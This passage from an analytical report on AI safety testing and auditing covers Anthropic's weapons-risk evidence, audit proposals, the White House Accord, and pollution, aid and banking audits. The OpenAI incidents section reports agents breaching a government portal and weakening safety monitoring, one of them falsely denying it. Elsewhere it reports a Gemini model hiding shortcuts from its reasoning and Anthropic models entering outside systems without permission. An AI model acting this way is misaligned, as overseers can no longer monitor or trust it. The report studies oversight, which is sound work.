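*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside group's assessment of Anthropic's conclusion, based only on the published evidence. It agrees that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but finds that the conclusion depends too heavily on a small number of people. The human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons. One of the three gave a score of 0 and the other two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, so a fourth opinion could change the overall result considerably.

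The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in the RNA test. The specialists had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer time and one million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The tokens cost $50, and the reviewers put a specialist's pay at about $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the specialists had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Anthropic's own results partly support this concern. In a second version of the test, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports of earlier attempts, and it did better on every measure, though the reports may have helped more than the extra time.

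Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomous behavior, but disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers found this highly concerning because the evidence was so subjective. They recommended that an outside assessor see all the private data behind the conclusion and be able to ask follow-up questions.

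Broader surveys have found that companies often omit information readers need to judge a test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, written by developers and outside testers from 2023 to 2025. They gave each report a score on nine items, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what was tested (1.25), and lowest on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three reports gave any information on that last item.

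These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that said nobody had reviewed the work and explained why would get full marks for that item. Google DeepMind's four reports scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so thoroughness varied even within one company. The scored reports also predate the latest system cards. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives the time limits, token allowances and number of attempts for its RNA test, and the reviewers could criticise the test only because the card included these details.

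Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card" stating who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work, along with the assumptions and limitations. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers only chemical and biological tests. Under it, companies would report, among other things, how they elicited a model's abilities, how well people did on the same tasks and how the results led to the conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) already compares companies on some of these points.

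Better reporting would make uninformative tests easier to spot, but it would not fix them. A company could complete every item on an audit card for a test that all models pass. If regulators checked only that the card was complete, it would become another form target, like the regional offices of Ghana's environment agency.

### Incidents at OpenAI

Release tests can also be checked against later events. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June, according to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. On 20 October, ABC News reported two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

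Most of these cases happened before OpenAI published its tests with Astra in September, so they are not evidence against those tests. Judging the earlier tests would require knowing which model was involved in each case and whether anyone had tested it for the same behaviour. The three cases described here still suggest which kinds of test could have given warning.

A test of hacking skill only partly covers the Medicare breach. It can show that a model is able to break into a system, but not whether an agent will do so while working. To find that out, testers have to give an agent an ordinary task and see whether it stays within its authority. The two monitoring cases are closer to what alignment tests examine. Google tried to tempt Gemini 4 Argon to sabotage safety monitoring, and the model did not do so. But OpenAI's agents apparently weakened monitoring without any such temptation, because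 they misread routine instructions. A sabotage test could miss such a mistake, even if it weakens monitoring just as much.

Even a well-designed test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority once in a million tasks. A company that tested it on 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing this, but would see about 20 cases once customers had given it 20 million tasks. Nineteen published cases are therefore compatible with honest, competent testing as well as with careless testing. Without the total number of tasks, nobody can calculate how often agents misbehave.

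OpenAI has since changed some of its alignment tests. According to the change log of Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026), the company had added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix by 22 September. This lets readers compare the old tests with the new ones, which they could not do if OpenAI had replaced the old figures.

### Pressure or difficulty

Google published an unfavourable result in October 2026, which is some evidence that pressure to look compliant doesn't explain most of what companies publish. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but those it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had partly learned to stop writing about its shortcuts,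 so anyone who judged it only by its written reasoning would have reported a large improvement.

Google had little legal reason to volunteer this, and the disclosure is hard to explain as an attempt to look good. But it did Google little harm, because the mistake supported the company's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement about Astra's hacking abilities probably did the company more harm, since it led to restrictions on a product. Patience (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that the same system card also documents a decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. Outsiders cannot count the unfavourable results that companies withheld, but these examples do not fit the claim that companies publish only good news.

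Many of the weaknesses in the biology tests also have innocent explanations. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a real weapon, leading specialists are scarce, and models improve faster than researchers can devise tests. Anthropic would face these problems even if no regulator or customer read its system cards.

Difficulty explains some other gaps less well. Anthropic could have stated which expert ratings would count as reaching CB-2, even if the choice was somewhat arbitrary. It could also have recruited more than three chemists and asked an outside group to check its conclusion. Secrecy may have hindered outside checks, but SecureBio had already reported on one of Anthropic's risk reports. These gaps leave the company free to decide what its results mean, as the argument about compliance pressure predicts. But rushing to release the model before a competitor's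 could have produced the same gaps, and the published documents do not show which was the cause.

Elicitation may help tell the two explanations apart, because companies also try to get the best performance from their models when they sell them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic advertised a project in which its models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The main RNA test of Mythos 5.1 had allowed two hours. This comparison proves little by itself, since Anthropic chose the shorter limit to match the time people had. But if outsiders regularly found that models did much better in advertisements than in safety tests of similar skills, difficulty would be a poor explanation, because it should affect both.

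## Checking whether rules were kept and whether they are good enough

Published documents seldom show whether a safety test was weak because the company rushed it, because the subject is difficult or because the company wanted to look good. An outsider who can read the company's records and question its staff is more likely to find out. In a compliance review, the outsider checks whether the company did what its own safety framework or a standard requires. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the framework, its thresholds and its tests are good enough for their purpose.

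### A company that keeps every rule

Under the invented framework for biological weapons, a company whose chatbot reaches the threshold may not release it until a filter is in place and specialists have spent two weeks trying to get past the filter. Suppose such a company installs the filter, the specialists find twelve ways past it in their two weeks, and the company releases the chatbot the next day. A compliance reviewer would find the filter switched on and two weeks of work on the specialists' timesheets, and would have to give the company a clean report, because the framework doesn't require the filter to withstand the specialists' attempts. An adequacy assessor would probably notice this omission on a first reading of the framework.

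Conversely, if the specialists had run out of ideas after nine days without getting past the filter, the company would have broken its rule, but the public would be safer than in the first case. Anthropic's round of tests that finished three days late looks like a harmless breach of this kind.

Suppose a release is acceptably safe only if the framework is adequate and the company followed it. If a is the chance that the framework is adequate, c is the chance that the company followed it, and the two are independent, then the chance that the release is safe is a × c. A clean result from a perfectly reliable compliance review raises this to a, so it cannot justify more confidence in the release than the reader already had in the framework. A favourable result from an equally reliable adequacy assessment raises it to c. If a is 50% and c is 90%, a clean compliance review raises the chance only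 from 45% to 50%. If a is 90% and c is 50%, it raises the chance from 45% to 90%. Compliance reviews are therefore most useful when companies have good rules and often break them.

### Who would review, and what they would see

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how outside reviewers could check whether companies follow their safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, but the paper names only Anthropic and the technology company G42 as having promised to commission reviews. Seven months later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) still found little evidence that outside checks covered compliance with frameworks. Companies mostly paid outsiders to test particular model abilities or to certify their information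 security.

No existing type of firm is well suited to the job. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of checking whether organisations follow rules, and of handling secrets, but they know little about the most advanced AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm could lead the review and bring in AI specialists as subcontractors. They describe three versions of a review:

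| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | The same, with a firm that tests AI | The same, with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also system logs, test results and direct testing |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of specific checks | A detailed list of specific checks |
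| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a breach | No delay to any release or other step | Some steps wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some steps wait until it complies in more areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review itself comes close to being easy to pass. An organisation chart shows that somebody is responsible for testing, but a careless company would have a chart too. Homewood and colleagues accept that such documents give limited assurance, and that a company free to choose when it is reviewed might wait until it expected a good result. They still consider a minimalist review a reasonable first step.

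Emails and interviews can reveal much more than board minutes. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. A reviewer who interviewed staff might have heard about these problems before the incident, even if the board minutes didn't mention them.

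Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because people work more carefully when they expect an audit and sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior managers. Some companies tie the risk they will accept to what competitors release, so a review showing credibly that one company is keeping its rules may also give the others less reason to relax theirs.

The same access creates dangers. Reviewers may leak secrets or help a thief find a weak point. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found that outside firms caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers who want to keep a client may be too generous. Employees may keep quiet because they fear their managers, or because a record that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could later help prove negligence. A yearly review may lead staff to change their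 habits for only a few weeks.

Almost any behaviour satisfies a vague commitment, so reviewing it becomes box-ticking. One solution is to translate each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give five sample controls for keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release: two designated monitors, a procedure for reporting incidents upwards, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release.

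These controls are much easier to check than the aim, but all five are form or action targets. A company could have the monitors and hold the meetings even if its safety case was wrong. A control for function would help, such as asking an outsider to pick ten claims from the safety case and test whether they still hold.

Reviewers also have a financial reason to focus on procedures. Gomez and colleagues compare audits by a company's internal audit department of its models, the systems around them and its governance. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are the most expensive, delay releases the most and go out of date the fastest. Audits of governance are cheap and their findings last. A company with a fixed audit budget could therefore get many more findings by auditing its governance than its models.

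### Four levels of assurance

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would assess both compliance and adequacy. Auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how thorough an audit was. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates from January 2026.

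| Level | Length and cost | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of several versions of a model; some internal documents; company statements taken largely on trust | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of some company tests; partial access to the model's workings; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
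| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

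AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits to reach it. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude after three weeks that there was no evidence a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm that the company had run its tests as described and followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

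The higher levels are partly meant to prevent findings that are true but misleading. An auditor might correctly report that a company's main product is well protected, without having seen a more dangerous model that only employees use. Another company might guard its public service carefully but leave the files that contain the model easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors and want auditors to examine the whole company to avoid them.

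However, the levels describe how sure an auditor can be, so a company could reach a high level under a weak standard. With inspections and tamper-evident records, an AAL-4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the company in the invented example had employed its specialists for exactly two weeks. The auditor would ask what the specialists had found only if the audit criteria required or allowed it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet developed a generally accepted set of criteria with enough detail.

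### Keeping audits from becoming box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues expect rigid standards to encourage box-ticking and loose ones to let companies shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose keeping the aims of an audit stable while letting the methods change with the technology. Auditors would choose their own tests and measures rather than only confirm results the company had selected. Before seeing any results, they would record which questions they meant to answer and what would count as success. They could widen the audit if they found something worrying, and would count it against the company if it refused access without a good reason.

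The two parts of this plan are in tension, because an auditor who fixes the criteria beforehand can't quietly lower them for a client but also can't fully anticipate what a new model will do. A sensible compromise might be to fix the criteria for the planned tests and report later findings under a separate heading, so that readers could tell which results were judged by criteria set in advance.

Somebody would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These powers would deal with honest auditors who set low standards only if the body also examined how demanding the audits were. The precedent is mixed,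 as Brundage and colleagues observe, because financial auditors still have conflicts of interest and can concentrate on procedure while missing larger problems. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably have more work and influence if governments adopted the plan.

Paying auditors the same fee whatever they find would not make them independent, because they may still worry about losing next year's contract. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay them. Brundage and colleagues called for urgent research into alternatives. Researchers have tried one of these with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

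### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The best record of an AI audit law in practice comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

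The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. When a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing the figure, although it might then face a claim under other laws. The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool picks good workers, and software that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.

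In practice, employers decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. An employer can decide that its recruiters make the real decisions, so it needs no audit. Outsiders can't easily challenge this because they don't see how much attention recruiters pay to the scores.

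For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest may have broken the law, used no automated hiring tool, or decided that their tool was exempt. The researchers could not tell which, a condition they called "null compliance".

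Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be that even-handed. Employers with bad results may also have stopped using their tools, in which case the law did some good that does not appear in the published figures. Or they may have decided that the law did not cover them and published nothing. A candidate can learn something about one employer's tool from a favourable audit, but the published audits together are poor evidence about hiring software in the city.

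*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years, which is not surprising because rejected candidates seldom know that software played a part. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of those may have an innocent explanation, but the difference suggests that the department's review resembled Test A, which nearly everyone passes whether or not anything is wrong.

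AI safety frameworks should be easier to enforce in some respects than New York's rules on hiring tools. California's SB 53 applies to developers above set levels of computing power and revenue, so a large company cannot decide for itself that it is exempt, and a regulator can watch a handful of companies more closely than all the employers in New York. But if a company can choose which models and safeguards its auditor examines, it has much the same freedom as an employer that decides whether the rules cover its hiring tool.

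### The White House Accord

Six companies now have to settle such questions for themselves. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

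- Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and should ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and oversee the repairs.

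On paper, the auditor must check more than compliance, because a control can be in place and still not work. The promise about hacking is a function target, and outsiders may notice when a company breaks it. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way of enforcing it. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies' first deadlines, which they agreed on in early December. The third column applies the categories from the World Bank study.

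| Deadline | Commitment | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Form |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Form |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Action |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Form |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to bring together an independent committee of directors to check whether the company is keeping to the Accord | Action |

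A company with dangerous models could meet all five. They may still be sensible first steps, because a company has to hire an auditor before it can learn anything from one. But if all six companies meet every deadline, the public will know little more about how safe their models are than it does now.

The companies will choose and hire their own auditors, and presumably pay them too. They also appear likely to write the minimum standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the signatories had committed to "minimum internal standards", and mentions no outside body that would draft or approve them. The companies have separately agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they do write the standards, they will have more influence over their own targets than most aid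 contractors, who need a funder to approve the logframe.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. None of the five commitments includes publishing their findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In her example, an audit firm agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. If the firm had also helped to design the safeguards, it would in effect be auditing its own work.

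Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calling for rules for auditors like himself. He thinks a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both have a commercial interest in such rules, since strict qualifications would keep out cheaper competitors and a well-regarded audit would be easier to sell. But some of the rules would cost established firms money too, particularly a ban on auditing safeguards they had helped design. The economic argument also supports their concern, because a company that only needs to have hired an auditor has little reason to pay for a demanding one.

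People can support self-regulation and still think the Accord is incomplete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the agreement in many ways a positive step but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The case for starting with compliance

A compliance reviewer can start with a standard the company has already written. An adequacy assessor has to decide how much risk is acceptable and which tests measure that risk, and qualified people may disagree about both for years. The company can dismiss an unfavourable adequacy assessment as one expert's opinion, but it will find it harder to dismiss evidence that it broke its own rule. Under SB 53, such evidence could also lead to a penalty.

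Companies break their rules, or come close to it, often enough to make checking worthwhile. Anthropic found four shortfalls when it reviewed its own record in 2024, and later disclosed the gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether a release had breached OpenAI's framework, and an independent reviewer might have settled this or at least shown which words caused the dispute. These cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that outsiders should not assume that c, the chance that a company followed its framework, is close to 100%. A minimalist review would almost certainly miss something like the filter gap, which reviewers could catch only by testing safeguards themselves.

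Compliance reviews may also make deeper assessments possible. For the first review, a company has to agree on confidentiality, find the relevant records and let its staff talk to outsiders. Later assessors could use the same arrangements. METR's work with Anthropic shows that access can grow. METR first reviewed a single report on sabotage and later measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR was judging Anthropic's conclusions from the beginning, so its experience does not show that compliance reviews have to come first. And an accounting firm that gains a company's trust will not help people who understand the models get access unless it includes them in its work.

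The main risk is that companies will respond to reviews by making vaguer promises, such as a promise to test their models "regularly". Homewood and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to list the commitments that are too vague to check. If companies had to publish that list, vague wording would no longer be a safe choice, and reviewers would be doing part of an adequacy assessor's job. They could also report what they noticed while checking the rules. In the invented example, the reviewer would still have to record that the company had complied, but could add that the specialists had found twelve ways past the filter.

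## Design features that keep targets informative

A reviewer who hopes for another contract may prefer not to mention that specialists found twelve ways past the company's filter. Pollution regulators, aid agencies and bank supervisors have had similar problems, and researchers have measured how well some of the remedies worked. Each remedy weakens at least one of the conditions that make easy targets attractive, such as an overseer who benefits from a pass or a penalty for failure that is too severe to risk.

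### Auditors whom the client cannot choose

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and send the readings to the state's pollution board. Factories could shop around for a cheap and lenient auditor, although the board could strike off auditors who cheated and no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

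Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed.
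- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat readings are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor who makes up a reading does best to choose one just below the limit, because it passes without looking too good.

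Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings at plants under the old system met the limit, but auditors reported that about 85% did. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Assuming auditors never failed a reading that met the limit, the chance that a reading over the limit would pass fell from about 65% to 14%, so the likelihood ratio of a pass fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Under the old system, a pass was weaker evidence than a pass on Test B, but under the new one it was considerably stronger.

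Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner, although a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Honest reports put these plants most at risk, since the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. The board could cut off a plant's water or electricity, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

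Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measurement, or if a plant could secretly pay the auditor more and nobody repeated the readings.

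The new system removed the auditor's incentive to give a passing result, at almost twice the usual fee. It did not change the targets, because the government had already set the pollution limits. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about how to prevent false reports, but little about easy targets.

No AI regime assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common pool, and under the White House Accord companies hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and business customers in high-risk sectors. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both want accurate results, but they recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. AI evaluators also need companies' permission to test the next model, which pollution auditors did not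 have to ask for. A common pool would therefore not make AI evaluators independent unless whoever ran it could also require companies to give them access.

### Audits that are certain to happen

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether the prospect of an audit is enough to change behaviour. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads, typically with about $8,800 of public money each. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. A randomly chosen group of villages learned before building began that an audit was certain. The auditors came as promised and read out their findings at an open village meeting.

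To measure missing money without relying on the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the villages had used. They also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, and built test roads to see how much material is lost in honest construction. The missing share of reported spending was 27.7% without the promise of an audit and 19.2% with it.

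Nobody could have worked this out from the auditors' reports. The auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and hardly any would have supported a prosecution. This may be why almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, perhaps as a substitute for stealing.

Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking. Invitations raised attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money by about 40%, but had little effect on the total amount missing. Anonymous comment forms reduced that amount only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads, who were part of the village government, handed them out, the comments were more favourable and just as much money went missing. The heads had apparently given the forms to their supporters. An AI company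 that chose which of its staff an auditor could interview might mislead the auditor in the same way.

Guaranteed audits help when an overseer does not look closely, but the benefit depends on what the auditors examine. Olken's engineers measured the road itself, while much of what the auditors found concerned paperwork. Each audit cost $335, and Olken estimated a net benefit of about $250 per village after allowing for taxes, villagers' time and the longer life of better roads. He thought that auditing a quarter or half of the villages at random might deter almost as much theft for much less money. Grady's plan to check aid contractors' work separately from its impact also includes random audits.

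AI companies face nothing like this. Unannounced inspections appear only at the highest of the four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which is not yet feasible. Outsiders can already do something closer to the engineers' work by testing a model after its release with their own methods and without the company's help. But they can't do this with models that only a company's employees can use.

### Disclosure that outsiders can enforce

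If journalists or rival experts could see the documents and complain, an overseer who never asks how hard a target was might start asking. Honig, Lall and Parks, in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?* (2022), the published version of their work on information requests, examined 20,686 projects financed by 12 aid agencies. They compared the change in an agency's project ratings after it gave outsiders a right to request information with the change at agencies that had no such policy at the time.

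The right to request information made almost no difference on its own, raising project ratings by 0.02 points on a six-point scale. Where people could also appeal to an independent body if the agency refused, ratings were 0.29 points higher, enough to move a middling project to nearly the 60th percentile. Honig and colleagues explain that officials have strong reason to refuse requests that would expose poor work, and that nobody inside the agency has much reason to stop them.

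Few people appeal. The World Bank decided only 71 appeals between 2010 and mid-2019, and only ten of those before the project had ended. Most of the benefit must therefore come from staff expecting that someone might appeal. In 2011 an activist in the Turkish city of Bartın asked the Bank for information about a disaster recovery project. She lost both her appeals because the Bank did not have it, but a staff member recalled that the case had frightened the office and contributed to "a culture of caution and carefulness".

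A single ruling can also lead to the release of many documents. In 2008 Britain's information commissioner ordered DFID to release the winning bid for a consultancy contract, along with the scores of all the bids. After that, DFID automatically accepted requests for such documents.

This evidence is weaker than the two experiments because agencies that set up an appeals body may have been improving in other ways. Ratings would also rise if fear of exposure led staff to promise less, but some of the other results make this explanation less likely. The benefit was larger in countries with a freer press and more active citizens, where people are better able to use the information, and smaller where the government was already well run. Lowering targets everywhere would not obviously produce this pattern.

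No AI regime appears to let an outsider appeal when a company withholds part of a safety report. Brundage and colleagues describe the closest arrangement, in which METR read a company's full safety document and could say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. But METR could not order the company to restore anything, and it needed the company's agreement to see the full text.

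An appeals body for AI would cost more than one for aid. Some of the disputed passages would describe how to make weapons or steal a model, so its members would need technical knowledge and very good security. Without publishing these passages, the body could still confirm that a cut was justified or require the company to state a result without the method.

### A failure that the tested party can survive

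Bank stress tests estimate whether banks have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, to survive a severe recession. In 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators tested the country's 19 largest banking groups and published each one's result. According to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, the Treasury had promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately. Ten of the 19 needed more capital. Nine raised it privately, and the Treasury provided it to the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC.

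European supervisors ran a similar test in 2010, with very different results:

| | United States, 2009 | European Union, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks that needed more capital | 10 | 7 |
| Public money for banks that failed | Promised to all of them | Varied by country |
| What followed | All ten filled the gap | Two Irish banks that had passed soon needed bailouts |

The seven banks that failed the 2010 EU stress test needed only €3.5 billion between them. BIS's *EU bank stress tests* (2010) reports that the test left out the possibility of a euro-area government defaulting, although banks held large amounts of government debt. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed in July. Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) reported that both were waiting for bailouts by the end of November.

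Schuermann (2016), in *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime*, suggests why the American test could be harsher. If nobody can rescue a bank that fails the test, announcing the failure may make the crisis worse, so supervisors may choose a mild scenario or assume small losses. The Treasury's promise let American regulators report bad news safely. On this account, the promise mattered more because it removed the regulators' own interest in a pass than because of its effect on the banks. It also cost little in the end, because the Treasury never used the fund it had set up for the purpose.

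However, the two tests differed in other ways. American regulators checked the banks' figures with their own models, while European regulators accepted some very optimistic profit forecasts in their early tests. In the European test of 2011, 42% of banks expected their profits to more than cover their losses in the crisis scenario, compared with 16% in the American test. *Banking's Final Exam*, a book on stress tests, points out that the bodies coordinating the European tests were new and small, and could recommend, but not require, that a bank raise capital. Some European governments also had rescue funds ready before the results came out. With only two tests to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the Treasury's promise.

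Failing a stress test hurts a bank even when there is a rescue fund. Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance*, looked at 12 American and European tests from 2010 to 2018 and found that share prices fell sharply at banks that failed and rose at banks that passed. The American banks that failed in 2009 could survive failing because they had a way to fix the problem, but they had to raise the money within six months.

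AI companies can sometimes fail a test without severe consequences. OpenAI could still sell Astra, with restrictions, after announcing that the model had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking, and Anthropic faced few automatic consequences when it crossed its threshold for automated research. A threshold that triggers almost nothing may lead to honest reports, but it may also provide very little protection.

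No AI regime has been designed to keep evaluation targets informative. A regulator could promise a quick retest to any company that reports a failure and fixes it, so that an honest report would delay a product by weeks rather than end it. But companies might come to rely on hasty repairs, much as banks may take more risks if they expect a rescue.

### Tests that someone else sets and renews

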